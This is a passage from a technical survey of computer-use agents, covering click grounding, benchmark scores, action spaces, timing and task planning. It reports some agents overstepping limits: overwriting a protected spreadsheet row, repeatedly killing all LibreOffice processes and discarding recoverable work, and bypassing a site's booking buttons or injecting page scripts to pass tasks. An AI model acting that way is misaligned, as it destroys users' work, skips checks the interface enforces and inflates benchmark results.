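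Suppose the target is an icon at (2843, 688) and the first guess is (2900, 640). The top-left corner of the crop is at (2388, 128). If the model finds the icon at (455, 560) within the crop, the program adds those coordinates to the corner's and gets (2843, 688). The first guess was 57 pixels too far right and 48 too high, but it was close enough to put the icon inside the crop.

This raised OS-Atlas-7B's accuracy from 18.9% to 40.2% with no further training. Accuracy depended on the size of the crop and was only 25.1% with 512-pixel squares, probably because the crop cut off context or missed the target. Two methods that zoomed in by halving the image three times reached only 31% to 32%.

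ReGround can't recover from a first guess in the wrong part of the screen. When asked to find the button for deleting a file or folder, it chose a tab in a code editor in the background. Li and colleagues therefore built ScreenSeekeR, in which GPT-4o first suggests where the target is likely to be and which elements should be near it, such as the "new" button that often sits beside a "delete" button. OS-Atlas-7B locates these areas, and the system searches the most promising one first, cropping further until GPT-4o accepts the result. Accuracy rose to 48.1%. GPT-4o hit only 0.8% of the targets on its own, so it could evidently predict how programs arrange their buttons even though it could rarely give the right coordinates.

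The second look can also serve as a check. Lee and colleagues use a critic to review an agent's clicks. They draw a red X on the screenshot where the agent proposes to click, and the critic identifies the element under it. In 30% of the training examples, they hid the agent's stated intention so that the critic would learn to use the screenshot instead of relying on that intention. *LookAgain* (2026) trains a single model to guess a position, inspect its guess and correct it.

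Every extra look requires another model call, so a system that always zooms wastes time on large, obvious buttons. *T2T Technical Report* (2026) describes a project that turns video tutorials into training data for agents. To avoid this waste, the project starts with a quick pass in which the model gives a point and its confidence. A slower pass with more reasoning handles the difficult cases, and a separate model checks uncertain answers in a cropped image.

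### Learning from single clicks

Reinforcement learning removes the awkwardness of training on digits. The model tries several answers to the same instruction, and a program rewards those that land in the box. The simplest reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the click is inside the box} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A graded variant also gives some credit for being close. One version, with the target's centre at $(x_c, y_c)$, is

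$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(x - x_c)^2 + (y - y_c)^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

where $h$ sets how fast the reward falls with distance.

A common method, group relative policy optimization, then compares each answer with the others in its group. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{sd}(r)},$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size. Limits on each update keep the model from changing too much at once.

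The table works this out for eight attempts at the Save icon, with $h$ set to 12 pixels.

| Click | Result | Reward, 1 or 0 | Advantage | Graded reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (102, 87) | Hit | 1 | +1.29 | 0.96 | +1.58 |
| (94, 94) | Hit | 1 | +1.29 | 0.83 | +1.23 |
| (109, 98) | Hit | 1 | +1.29 | 0.60 | +0.57 |
| (114, 92) | Miss by 2 pixels | 0 | −0.77 | 0.50 | +0.26 |
| (95, 70) | Miss, above the icon | 0 | −0.77 | 0.23 | −0.51 |
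| (124, 90) | Hits the next icon | 0 | −0.77 | 0.14 | −0.78 |
| (52, 93) | Miss, to the left | 0 | −0.77 | 0.00 | −1.17 |
| (410, 310) | Miss, far away | 0 | −0.77 | 0.00 | −1.17 |

The simple reward gives 1 to each of the three clicks that hit and 0 to each of the five that miss, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. A hit gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = 1.29 and a miss gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. All hits count equally, and a click that misses by two pixels gets the same penalty as one on the other side of the window.

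The graded reward distinguishes them, but it also gives the click at (114, 92) a positive advantage even though it misses the icon, so training would make that click more likely. That may be useful early on, when nearly every attempt fails. If all eight clicks miss, or all eight succeed, the simple rewards are identical, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the example.

Reinforcement learning seems to need few examples, at least when the model already specialises in interfaces. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) used it to train one such model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, to narrow its view in stages. The result scored 52.8% on Li and colleagues' benchmark with 18,500 training samples, whereas UGround's 7-billion-parameter model had used about 10 million. Much of this apparent efficiency came from UI-TARS's earlier training. When the same method started from a general model, it raised the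 score by 11.9 points, from 26.8% to about 39%.

*Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025) trains a model without any labelled boxes, by rewarding predictions that fall where the model's other predictions for the same instruction cluster. But if the model consistently picks the wrong icon, this training would reinforce the mistake.

### ScreenSpot-Pro, from 19% to 93%

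The original ScreenSpot soon became too easy for comparing the best models. Its images were often crops from larger screens, and the average target covered 2.01% of the image. Wu and colleagues also found errors in about 11% of its labels and released a corrected version, ScreenSpot-V2.

ScreenSpot-Pro, which Li and colleagues first posted in January 2025, uses full-screen screenshots from 23 applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB. People with at least five years' experience with the program captured them during their normal work, with display scaling turned off. The benchmark has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot. The average target covers 0.07% of the image, or a square about 76 pixels wide on a 4K screen. The Save icon in the example covers a tenth of that area.

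Icons were much harder to find than text. OS-Atlas-7B, the best model at launch, found 28.1% of the targets with a text label but only 4.0% of those without one. Professional programs have hundreds of unlabelled symbols that rarely appear on the web pages these models learned from.

Scores have since risen steeply. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook Holo2, a specialised model that had led with 66.1%. The latest figure in the table comes from OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra.

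| Date | System | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B | Specialised model | 18.9% |
| April 2025 | ScreenSeekeR | OS-Atlas-7B, with GPT-4o guiding the search | 48.1% |
| October 2025 | GUI-Spotlight | Specialised model that narrows its view | 52.8% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | General model | 72.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | General model, without tools | 92.7% |

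OpenAI lists 76.9% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It measured the Claude score on Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards. GPT-6 Astra had no tools, so it could not crop the image the way ScreenSeekeR did. It missed about 115 of the 1,581 targets, while OS-Atlas-7B had missed about 1,280. Some of GPT-6 Astra's misses may be due to faulty labels, although at least two annotators checked each label.

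Larger images explain part of the rise, as they do for reading, but not all of it. Qwen2-VL-7B accepts images of any size but scored 1.6% at the benchmark's launch, while OS-Atlas-7B, the same model with grounding training, scored 18.9%.

Small specialised models have improved too. *BiGrounder* (2026), with 4 billion parameters, scored 66.6% in November 2026, about what the best specialised model had scored a year earlier.

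### What one clear target leaves out

For each ScreenSpot-Pro item, the model picks one point on a still image. The target is always in the image, and reviewers rewrote any instruction that could refer to more than one element. Li and colleagues did not have agents carry out tasks in these programs, because of possible licensing problems.

People often give less precise instructions than benchmarks do. *ElderBench* (2026) collected older adults' requests to phone agents and compared them with the instructions in existing benchmarks. Of these requests, 19.3% were indirect, such as a complaint that the sound was too low to hear. Another 12.9% had an unclear reference, such as a request to add "this number" to the blacklist. The benchmark instructions included neither kind.

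A good planner can fix many such instructions before they reach the locator. When GPT-4o rewrote ScreenSpot's short instructions in more detail, UGround's accuracy rose from 73.3% to 81.4% and OS-Atlas-7B's from 82.5% to 85.1%. *Zoom to Essence* (2026), which needs no training, also has the model refine the instruction before searching. Refinement helped more when the model reasoned first, and ambiguity seemed to hurt smaller models more. But if the planner misinterprets the instruction, for example by matching "this number" to the wrong caller, even an accurate locator will find the wrong entry.

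A model that always returns a point will return one even for a button that isn't there. In the 2024 SeeAct paper, Zheng and colleagues found the same tendency when they examined 100 failures with numbered boxes. In 54% of them, the element GPT-4V was trying to select had no usable box or number. The right answer in those cases was "not available", but the model made up a number.

Training data encouraged this habit. Of the earlier datasets that *GroundGUI* compares, only JEDI had examples with a missing target. Datasets are usually made by choosing an element on the screen and writing an instruction for it, so the target is always present. *GroundGUI* adds cases in which the correct response is to abstain. *LookAgain* creates such cases by painting over the target in an existing screenshot, but they make up only about 600 of the 70,000 examples in the first phase of its training and 300 of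 the 20,000 in the second.

Letting a model abstain makes it less likely to invent a target but more likely to overlook one. The first prompt in *T2T Technical Report* asks the model whether the target is present, but tells it to prefer "yes" if there is a plausible match, even a small icon. Only the slower second pass includes an explicit warning against guessing a position from the usual layout. For a live agent, a cautious first pass may be better, because clicking the wrong button can change a file, while missing a target usually just means looking again.

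A user may give an agent an instruction that it cannot carry out, such as to click a setting that the program does not have or to meet two contradictory requirements. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) argues that the agent should then stop and report the conflict. Doing so takes judgment about the task as well as the ability to find elements.

Changes to an interface can also mislead models. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) systematically altered screens and found that grounding models were brittle. Some of the errors look like shortcuts. Told to click the "First Name" text box, one model clicked the words "First Name" above it. Told to click "Egypt", another clicked the arrow beside the word. A third, told to find the button above a certain date, explained its choice as a way to save a recipe to the user's favourites, which nobody had asked for. Matching text works well when the label is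 itself the clickable element, so a benchmark full of labelled buttons may not expose this shortcut.

Dragging needs two points instead of one. If a model had an independent 92.7% chance of hitting each point, it would hit both 86% of the time. The end point may also have no box, such as a position halfway along a slider or an empty spot in a drawing. ScreenSpot-Pro has no items of this kind, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a model would do on the puzzle in *OSWorld 2.0* where GPT-5.5 could not drag the pieces into place.

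### From better clicks to finished tasks

In 2024, better grounding greatly increased the number of whole tasks an agent could complete. Wu and colleagues let GPT-4o plan tasks in *OSWorld* but took the coordinates from specialised models. GPT-4o completed 5.0% of the tasks alone, 9.2% with SeeClick and 14.6% with OS-Atlas-7B. The planner was the same each time, so the gain came from more accurate clicks, but about 85% of the tasks failed even with OS-Atlas-7B.

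More recent gains are smaller. *BiGrounder* repeated this kind of test with several locators, giving each the same GPT-4o planner and the same limit on interactions. BiGrounder's model had the highest success rate on both benchmarks, by a modest margin. The planner may partly explain why the margin was modest. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and once a locator reliably finds the elements GPT-4o describes, a more accurate locator doesn't help when GPT-4o chooses the wrong element.

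The newest models show a similar pattern, though the comparison is looser because they differ in much more than grounding. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 23.1% of targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, while GPT-6 Astra missed 7.3%, about two thirds fewer. On the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that run without internet access, OpenAI reports that the partial score rose from 65.7% to 72.6%, so the credit lost fell by only a fifth.

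An audit of failed runs also suggests that grounding is no longer the main obstacle it was in SeeAct's time. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest decisive error in 122 genuine failures on five web and desktop benchmarks. In nine of them, or 7%, the agent had chosen the wrong coordinates or the wrong control. The reviewers often disagreed about causes, so the exact share is uncertain, but it would have to be several times larger to change the conclusion. The audit did not cover specialised professional software, where targets are smaller. Dong and colleagues warn that good grounding scores there do not guarantee good work.

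## Carrying out actions: clicks, code, tools and timing

To save the June budget, an agent can click the Save icon, press Ctrl+S, or run a short program that writes the new total into the file without opening a spreadsheet window. Its options depend on its action space, the set of commands the harness lets it issue. Four kinds of command are common.

GUI actions imitate a person using a mouse and keyboard. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) counts eleven in the standard *OSWorld* set-up, including `click`, `drag`, `scroll`, `type` and `key`, along with `wait` and a command that ends the task. The PyAutoGUI scripts that GPT-6 Astra writes also count as GUI actions, since they move the mouse and press keys.

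Browser commands add operations specific to browsers. The 15 browser tools in Artificial Analysis' office study include commands for opening an address, going back, searching the page and switching tabs.

Code actions are scripts or shell commands that change files or applications directly. They bypass the graphical interface, so the agent doesn't need to know where anything is on the screen.

Application tools are ready-made functions such as "create a sheet" or "install an extension". Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCPWorld* (2025), a test bed for agents that use such tools, describes how agents call them. When the harness connects to an application's MCP server, the server sends each tool's name, description and required inputs. The harness shows these to the model in the same format as its own commands.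 If the model calls a tool, the harness passes the call to the server and returns the result as text or an image.

### Forty files, renamed four ways

Suppose a folder contains forty scanned receipts, `scan_01.pdf` to `scan_40.pdf`, and the user wants them to be `2026-06_01.pdf` to `2026-06_40.pdf`.

| Kind of action | What the agent sends | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| GUI actions | For each file: click it, press F2, type the new name, press Enter | 160 |
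| Browser commands, if the files are in a web drive | Open the folder's address once, then for each file: click it, press the rename shortcut, send the new name and Enter together | 121 |
| Application tool | `rename_file(old, new)` for each file | 40 |
| Code action | One loop in the shell | 1 |

The loop is a single line:

```
for f in scan_*.pdf; do mv -n "$f" "2026-06_${f#scan_}"; done
```

It replaces `scan_` with `2026-06_` in the name of each matching file. A careful agent would list the folder before and after, which makes three steps.

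The 160 GUI actions also give the agent more chances to make a mistake. If each action independently worked 99.5% of the time, all 160 would work in only 45% of attempts, since $0.995^{160} \approx 0.45$. The agent can notice and correct a mistake, but that takes more steps. With code, one wrong character in the pattern can make all forty names wrong.

The number of actions depends on what the software offers. Ubuntu's file manager has a window for renaming files in bulk, and an agent that knows about it needs fewer than ten GUI actions. The agent would need only one call to an application tool that accepted a pattern. If each filename had to include the date printed on the receipt, the agent would have to read all forty receipts whichever method it used.

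### What a script can miss

Without the `-n` in the loop, `mv` normally replaces any file that already has the new name, with no confirmation prompt. The file manager would block the rename. Programs contain many such rules, and a script that bypasses the interface usually bypasses them too.

In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent helps an accountant fill in a purchase-order form. It must check each team's requests against a manager's rules, some of which change while it works, and add the approved purchases to a workbook that contains a protected row. An Excel workbook is a compressed folder of XML text files, so a program can change a cell without starting Excel. GPT-5.5 edited the XML directly and overwrote the protected row instead of adding the purchases after the existing entries.

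Excel's cell locks show how easily this can happen. Excel blocks typing in a locked cell, but the lock is only a setting in the file that Excel enforces, so a script can write to the cell anyway. Clicking did not guarantee success on this task either. Claude Opus 4.7 worked closer to the visible workbook and left its structure intact, but it missed one of the approvals.

A script can also produce the wrong kind of result. Another *OSWorld 2.0* task requires an animated slide in WPS, an office suite, using its Morph transition. GPT-5.5 watched the tutorial and identified the right effects, but generated the animation as a series of pictures. A viewer might accept the result, but nobody could edit the objects on the slide afterwards.

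In a third run, LibreOffice became unstable while GPT-5.5 was preparing a presentation. The agent killed every LibreOffice process five times, which would also have closed any other documents the user had open. When a prompt then appeared with an option to recover the lost work, the agent clicked "Discard" and confirmed the choice.

Graphical interfaces show information that a command may not return. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) gives disabled buttons and colour-coded warnings as examples. An agent can tell from a greyed-out "Submit" button that a required field is still empty, whereas a script that writes to the database may get no such signal. The survey also mentions old business software and industrial systems that have no programmatic interface. It cites an estimate that 60% to 80% of enterprise workflows are accessible only through graphical interfaces, but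 the figure dates from 2018.

*ClawGUI* (2026), a framework for phone agents, notes that users also cannot easily observe command-line work or intervene in it. Its assistant uses commands where an application supports them and otherwise operates the application through its screen.

### Code is cheaper, if the agent can write its own

Artificial Analysis ran its 52 office tasks a second time without a browser. The models received the same briefs and files, but had only three tools: one to run code, one to view an image and one to finish.

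| Model | Cost per attempt, browser | Cost per attempt, code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.17 | $0.087 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.90 | $0.94 |

Code roughly halved Terra's cost and cut Opus's by two thirds. On the longer banking tasks, it cut costs by about 80% for Terra and 90% for GPT-6 Luna. The top models also scored two to three points higher with code, about as many points as they had lost in the browser. They had lost those points mostly by misreading the screen, which code avoids because a program that opens the file gets its values as exact text. The comparison slightly disadvantaged code, because some briefs named actions in the Office interface, such as cutting with Ctrl+X, and Artificial Analysis left them unchanged.

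Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite result in *GUI vs. CLI*. They tested GUI agents and command-line (CLI) agents on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, with the same goals, starting files and final checks for both. GUI agents could use only screenshots, clicks and keys. CLI agents had to use a library of prepared commands called CLI-Anything, and could not write code that edited the files directly. The best GUI agent, which used GPT-5.4, passed every check on 59.1% of the tasks. The best CLI agent, which used the newer GPT-5.5, did so on 48.2%, and the CLI agent using GPT-5.4 did so on only 24.3%.

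Most of this gap came from the library. Zhou and colleagues compared its commands with the final checks and found that the commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the checks. They then had GPT-5.5 repair the library until it covered every check, and reran the tasks.

| Tasks | GUI, GPT-5.4 | Original commands, GPT-5.5 | Repaired commands, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 440 | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |
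| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| Graphics debugging | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Web | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Average time | 456 s | 188 s | 163 s |

The 69.3% is an upper bound because the repairs used information from the checks. Even so, the repaired commands did no better on web tasks and slightly worse on spreadsheets and documents. An agent that has the right command available may still fail to pick it or use it correctly.

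Two tasks show the difference. One was to draw a four-page diagram of a software system in draw.io, a diagram editor. The command-line agents created the pages, shapes and connectors directly, while the GUI agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing. The other task was to add four chapter labels to a recording in the audio editor Audacity. The GUI agents used the program's label track, but every command-line agent failed because the command library had no reliable way to create one.

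Zhou and colleagues also tested whether GUI agents fail because they don't know the menus. For 176 tasks, they added step-by-step directions to the instructions, such as which menu to open and when to confirm a dialog. GPT-5.4 finished 21% faster, but its pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, a gain of one task. The directions evidently saved some searching, but most of the failures had other causes.

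Two other comparisons fit this pattern. *OpenComputer* (2026), the benchmark from which Zhou and colleagues adapted their tasks, found that GUI agents passed more of 343 shared tasks than Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent. Claude Code was faster, averaging 141 seconds per task, against 288 for GPT-5.4 and 622 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both worked through the screen. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested phone agents on 45 tasks chosen to favour commands, such as filtering many items by several conditions. Every command-line agent beat every GUI agent, in about half as many steps. But the command-line agents included Claude Opus 4.7, while the GUI agents used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so some of the lead must come from the difference in models.

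The office study let agents write whatever code they needed, which probably explains most of its disagreement with Zhou and colleagues. Office files also suit code especially well, because their formats are documented, and widely used libraries can read and write them.

### Mixing clicks and code

In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents may choose between the graphical interface (GUI) and the terminal as they work. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and file operations. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on code and files and the same share on the GUI.

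*OSWorld 2.0* suggests that switching back and forth without settling on an approach is a cause of failure. MiniMax M3 did this most, in 24% of its activity, and scored zero on 45% of the tasks, compared with 31% for Opus and 19% for GPT-5.5. But MiniMax M3 is also a much weaker model, and an agent that keeps failing has good reason to try something else. One run per model is not enough to tell whether switching causes failure or results from it, and the paper calls the patterns descriptive.

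In 2025, Jia and colleagues added 158 MCP tools for seven applications to *OSWorld* and let agents choose between a tool and a GUI action at every step. In their example, installing an extension in the code editor VS Code takes one tool call or at least four GUI steps.

| Model, up to 50 steps | Success, GUI only | Success, GUI and tools | Average steps, GUI only | Average steps, GUI and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
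| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 44.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 40.3 | 29.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% | 24.7 | 20.1 |

The models that were worst at clicking gained most, because the tools let them avoid it. All three models are now old. Current models click far better, so tools would probably raise their success rates less but should still save steps. The gains may also be somewhat inflated, because Jia and colleagues made 72 of their candidate tools from programs that o3 had written to solve *OSWorld* tasks, although reviewers later removed tools that were useful for only one task.

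The study reports a "tool invocation rate" of only 36.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet, the highest of any single model, and concludes that models underuse tools. This rate is the share of all tasks in which the agent both succeeded and made the recommended choice, meaning it used a tool where one would help and none where it wouldn't. Claude succeeded on 43.3% of the tasks, so its rate could not have been higher than that. It made the recommended choice in 84% (36.3 / 43.3) of the tasks it completed, so the low rate mostly reflects failed tasks. Counting only successful tasks also partly explains why the study found that models with higher tool invocation rates were more accurate.

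Choosing among many tools was difficult, however. The harness normally gave the model only the tools for the current application. When it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158, success within 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. Combining tools was harder still. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded 16.7% of the time on tasks that called for four rounds of tool use, although it never succeeded on them with the GUI alone.

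### Several actions per step

Batching makes clicking more like code, because the agent plans a whole sequence and then runs it. The forty files need 160 GUI actions, but an agent that handles ten files per batch could rename them in four steps. It would not see the screen change during a batch, so if the file manager re-sorted the list after the first rename, the next click could land on the wrong file.

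*OSWorld 2.0* ran two Claude models with and without batching.

| Model | Actions per step | Binary completion | Partial score | Actions per task | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | 191 | $76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 482 | 103 | $72.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 | $35.8 |
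| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 597 | 161 | $33.6 |

Batching cut the number of steps by about half, but the agents issued at least about twice as many actions, and the cost fell by only 5% or 6%. Completion rose by about two tasks out of 108 for Opus 4.8 and about five for Opus 4.7, whose partial score hardly changed. Differences this small could be chance. There is no sign that taking a few actions at a time without seeing the screen in between did much harm, but the agents could choose when to batch and may have done so only for predictable sequences, such as filling in a form.

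### When the screen changes first

An agent bases every action on an earlier screenshot, and the screen may have changed since. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average delay between observation and action of 6.5 seconds in *OSWorld* and 4 to 15 seconds on Android phones. The delay rarely matters in a spreadsheet, because the cell beside "June" stays where it is.

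*OSWorld 2.0* has a task in which timing does matter. The user wants the Deluxe Suite at Le Meurice, a Paris hotel, on a travel site called TravelHub. A promotional pop-up drifts around the screen, covering part of the search results. In one run, the agent saw the pop-up at the upper right, located its Close button and clicked there. By the next screenshot the pop-up had moved to the lower left, and later it was at the middle right. The agent read each screenshot correctly but kept missing the button.

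Suppose the Close button is $w$ pixels wide and moves sideways at $v$ pixels per second. A click aimed at its centre arrives after a delay of $\Delta t$ seconds, and hits only if

$$v \, \Delta t \le \frac{w}{2}.$$

If the button is 24 pixels wide and moves at 100 pixels per second, it travels 650 pixels in 6.5 seconds. A click aimed at its center would have to arrive within 0.12 seconds. With the 6.5-second delay, the agent could hit only a button that moved slower than 2 pixels per second. Better grounding does not help, because the coordinates were right when the model chose them. To aim ahead of the button, the agent would have to predict its own delay to within 0.12 seconds, and the pop-up would have to stay on course.

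Some agents got past the pop-up, including one Opus 4.7 run that reached the checkout. After repeated trouble with the pop-up and some unresponsive buttons, GPT-5.5 searched the site's code, found the internal addresses behind the booking buttons, and called one directly to open the checkout. It earned full marks, though the user had asked it to select a room on the page. On a real site, calling the address directly could skip checks that the buttons enforce. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their 216 runs.

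*OSWorld 2.0* labels six tasks as having a continuously changing screen. GPT-5.5 finished half of them and Opus 4.7 a third, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus finished none. GPT-5.5 passed one of the six, the dinosaur game built into Chrome, by inserting a script into the page that read the pixels and sent the key presses. Its score on these tasks is therefore poor evidence that it can react to a moving screen through screenshots and clicks.

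### Waiting, and when to stop waiting

Most harnesses handle timing with a fixed pause after each action. Su and colleagues found pauses from 0 to 10 seconds in the official *OSWorld* scripts for different agents. A short pause can capture a half-loaded page, and a long one wastes time. They express the cost of one step as

$$W = \max(0,\; t_{\text{next}} - t_{\text{ready}}) + c\,(P + S),$$

where $t_{\text{ready}}$ is when the screen is ready, $t_{\text{next}}$ is when the agent looks again, and $c$ is the cost of a wasted step. $P$ is 1 if the agent looks too early and $S$ is 1 if its action was stale, meaning that it was valid on the screenshot but no longer valid on the screen. Otherwise they are 0. With a fixed pause of 3 seconds, a page that loads in 1 second leaves the agent idle for 2. A page that takes 8 seconds makes it look too early and waste a step.

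NightWatch replaces the fixed pause with a second model of only 0.8 billion parameters, which checks the screen ten times a second. This model answers set questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the page is still loading, and gives each answer a probability, but it doesn't choose actions. Simple rules then decide whether to interrupt the main model's reasoning, cancel an action whose target has changed, or wake the agent because the screen has settled. In one colour-matching game, the agent chose the cyan square but took 5.8 seconds to produce the click. The squares had rotated by then and the click would have hit orange, so NightWatch cancelled it.

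Su and colleagues ran 100 OSWorld-Verified tasks three times each with MiMo-V2.6-Flash as the agent. With NightWatch, the share of stale actions fell from 17.4% to 8.3%, and the share of premature observations from 9.6% to 2.6%. Time spent outside the main model's calls fell by a third, from 197 to 133 seconds per task, and total time fell by 8%. The success rate hardly changed, at 66.3% without NightWatch and 68.0% with it, so on ordinary desktop software stale actions seem to slow the agent down more than they make it fail.

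Success rose from 39.5% to 44.2% on 49 web tasks with moving content, a difference of about two tasks. The evidence for a real gain is weak. When Su and colleagues rebuilt the fixed-pause baseline inside their own controller, it scored 33.3%, so the two versions of the baseline differed by more than the reported improvement. A second, smaller agent gained nothing. NightWatch also cannot help when the screen changes faster than the main model can produce an action, as with the TravelHub pop-up, because it discards stale clicks without making new ones any faster.

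### Where the time goes

The most detailed breakdown of an agent's time comes from *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025), which timed Agent S2, a composed agent, on 37 *OSWorld* tasks. GPT-4.1 did the planning and, after each action, assessed whether it had worked. A smaller model found the coordinates.

| Application | Planning | Reflection | Finding coordinates | Screenshots and actions |
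|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc | 51.4% | 36.9% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| GIMP | 48.9% | 45.2% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| VLC, a media player | 59.2% | 15.9% | 6.1% | 5.4% |

Most of the remaining time went to looking up instructions at the start. Across all applications, planning and reflection took between 75% and 94% of the time. Making every click and screenshot in Calc instantaneous would have shortened the tasks by less than 3%.

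Long tasks also slowed down as they went on. Each call to the model included the history of earlier steps, so late steps could take three times as long as early ones. Creating a user account with access to a single folder took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes. Double-spacing two paragraphs took 12 minutes, while a person needs less than 30 seconds.

Agents also took unnecessary steps. Abhyankar and colleagues wrote an efficient human solution for each of the 369 tasks and compared 16 agents against these solutions. The leading agents used 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. The best one completed 42.5% of the tasks but scored only 17.4% on the strictest measure of efficiency.

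These agents are obsolete, and the balance has shifted somewhat. In more recent runs by Su and colleagues that used a fixed pause, calls to the main model took about 70% of the time. Pauses matter more as models get faster. With the 3-second pauses in *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent that takes 318 single actions waits for about 16 minutes.

In OpenAI's newer figures for *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. These are simulated times for the tasks that work without internet access. A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per task on the full benchmark, so Astra is probably faster than a person on many of these tasks, though it earns less than three-quarters of the credit.

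Short office work is much quicker. Artificial Analysis estimates 1.5 minutes per browser task for GPT-6 Astra, 1.9 for GPT-6.1 Terra, 7.8 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 60.4 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. It calculates these times from how many tokens each model generates and how fast, so they exclude page loading and pauses.

### Acting while the model thinks

Much of the work on continuous control uses video games, which keep running while the agent decides what to do. *LiveCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which agents mine blocks and craft objects in an open world, separates slow reactions from other failures by varying the game's speed. While the model chooses its next action, the game can run at normal speed, run at a half or a quarter of that speed, or pause. The screen, mouse and keyboard stay the same. An agent that succeeds when the game pauses and fails at normal speed can evidently read the screen and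 choose suitable actions, but not fast enough.

Even an agent that reasoned instantly would miss events if it received frames too rarely. In *Realtime-Bench* (2026), agents receive one frame per second, and an enemy can change direction between two frames. More frames would help, but they take more computation and can arrive faster than the model can process them.

One remedy is to produce the next actions while the current ones are still running. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) describes game agents that receive a frame and send an action every 200 milliseconds. The model receives the recent frames and the queue of pending actions, and adds a new chunk of actions to the end. If a call to the model takes $L$ seconds, the queue must last at least $L$ seconds when the call begins, or the agent runs out of actions before the new chunk arrives. The new chunk must also last at least $L$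 seconds to cover the next call, so the model has to plan at least $2L$ seconds ahead. With a 2-second call, the queue and the new chunk each need ten actions, and the last action runs about four seconds after the frame it was based on. This keeps the agent moving, but by itself it would not catch the TravelHub pop-up, because the click would still be aimed at an old position.

In *AutoPILOT* (2026), the model instead writes a small control program that keeps reading the screen and reacting to it while the model thinks about what to do next. For the pop-up, such a program could find the Close button in each new frame and click it at once, without waiting for the slow model. GPT-5.5's script for the dinosaur game worked on the same principle, except that it ran inside the web page.

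## Planning and breaking a task into parts

An agent that reads the screen correctly and clicks accurately still has to decide what to do next. This decision is easy for the June budget, because the plan has four steps in an obvious order. The expense claim in *OSWorld 2.0* is harder. The user attended a conference and gave a talk at Stanford, and wants to be reimbursed for registration, flights and accommodation. The plan has to list the subtasks, put them in a workable order, and identify each one's preconditions, meaning what the agent must have or know before starting it. When a subtask fails, the agent needs a new plan.

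### The expense claim as a graph

The claim breaks down into about nine subtasks.

| | Subtask | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the reimbursement rules | Nothing |
| 2 | Collect receipts and tickets from the inbox | 1, for the evidence required |
| 3 | Match each amount to a bank charge | 2 |
| 4 | Find the employee number and cost centre in an earlier claim | Nothing |
| 5 | Put the evidence into three documents | 2 |
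| 6 | Create the claim and fill in its header | 1 and 4 |
| 7 | Enter the five expense lines | 3 and 6 |
| 8 | Attach the documents | 5 and 6 |
| 9 | Review and submit | 7 and 8 |

Drawing an arrow from each subtask to the ones that need it produces a directed acyclic graph, a set of arrows without loops. A valid plan is any order in which every subtask comes after those it needs. Nine subtasks can be arranged in 362,880 ways, of which 74 are valid here, so a planner has some choice of order but must respect the dependencies.

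The run that *OSWorld 2.0* traces followed one of the 74 valid orders, so its errors in the daily allowance and the attachments did not come from doing the steps in the wrong order. The agent read the rules at step 9, opened the inbox at step 10, found the earlier claim at step 139 and checked the bank at step 249. It wrote a script to build the documents at step 274, filled in the header at step 290 and submitted the claim at step 492.

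The graph also shows what to redo when something changes. If a corrected hotel receipt arrives after the agent has entered the expense lines, the agent has to repeat the bank check and update one document, one expense line and one attachment. The employee number and the header stay the same. If a charge is missing from the bank account, reordering the steps won't help, and the agent should ask the user.

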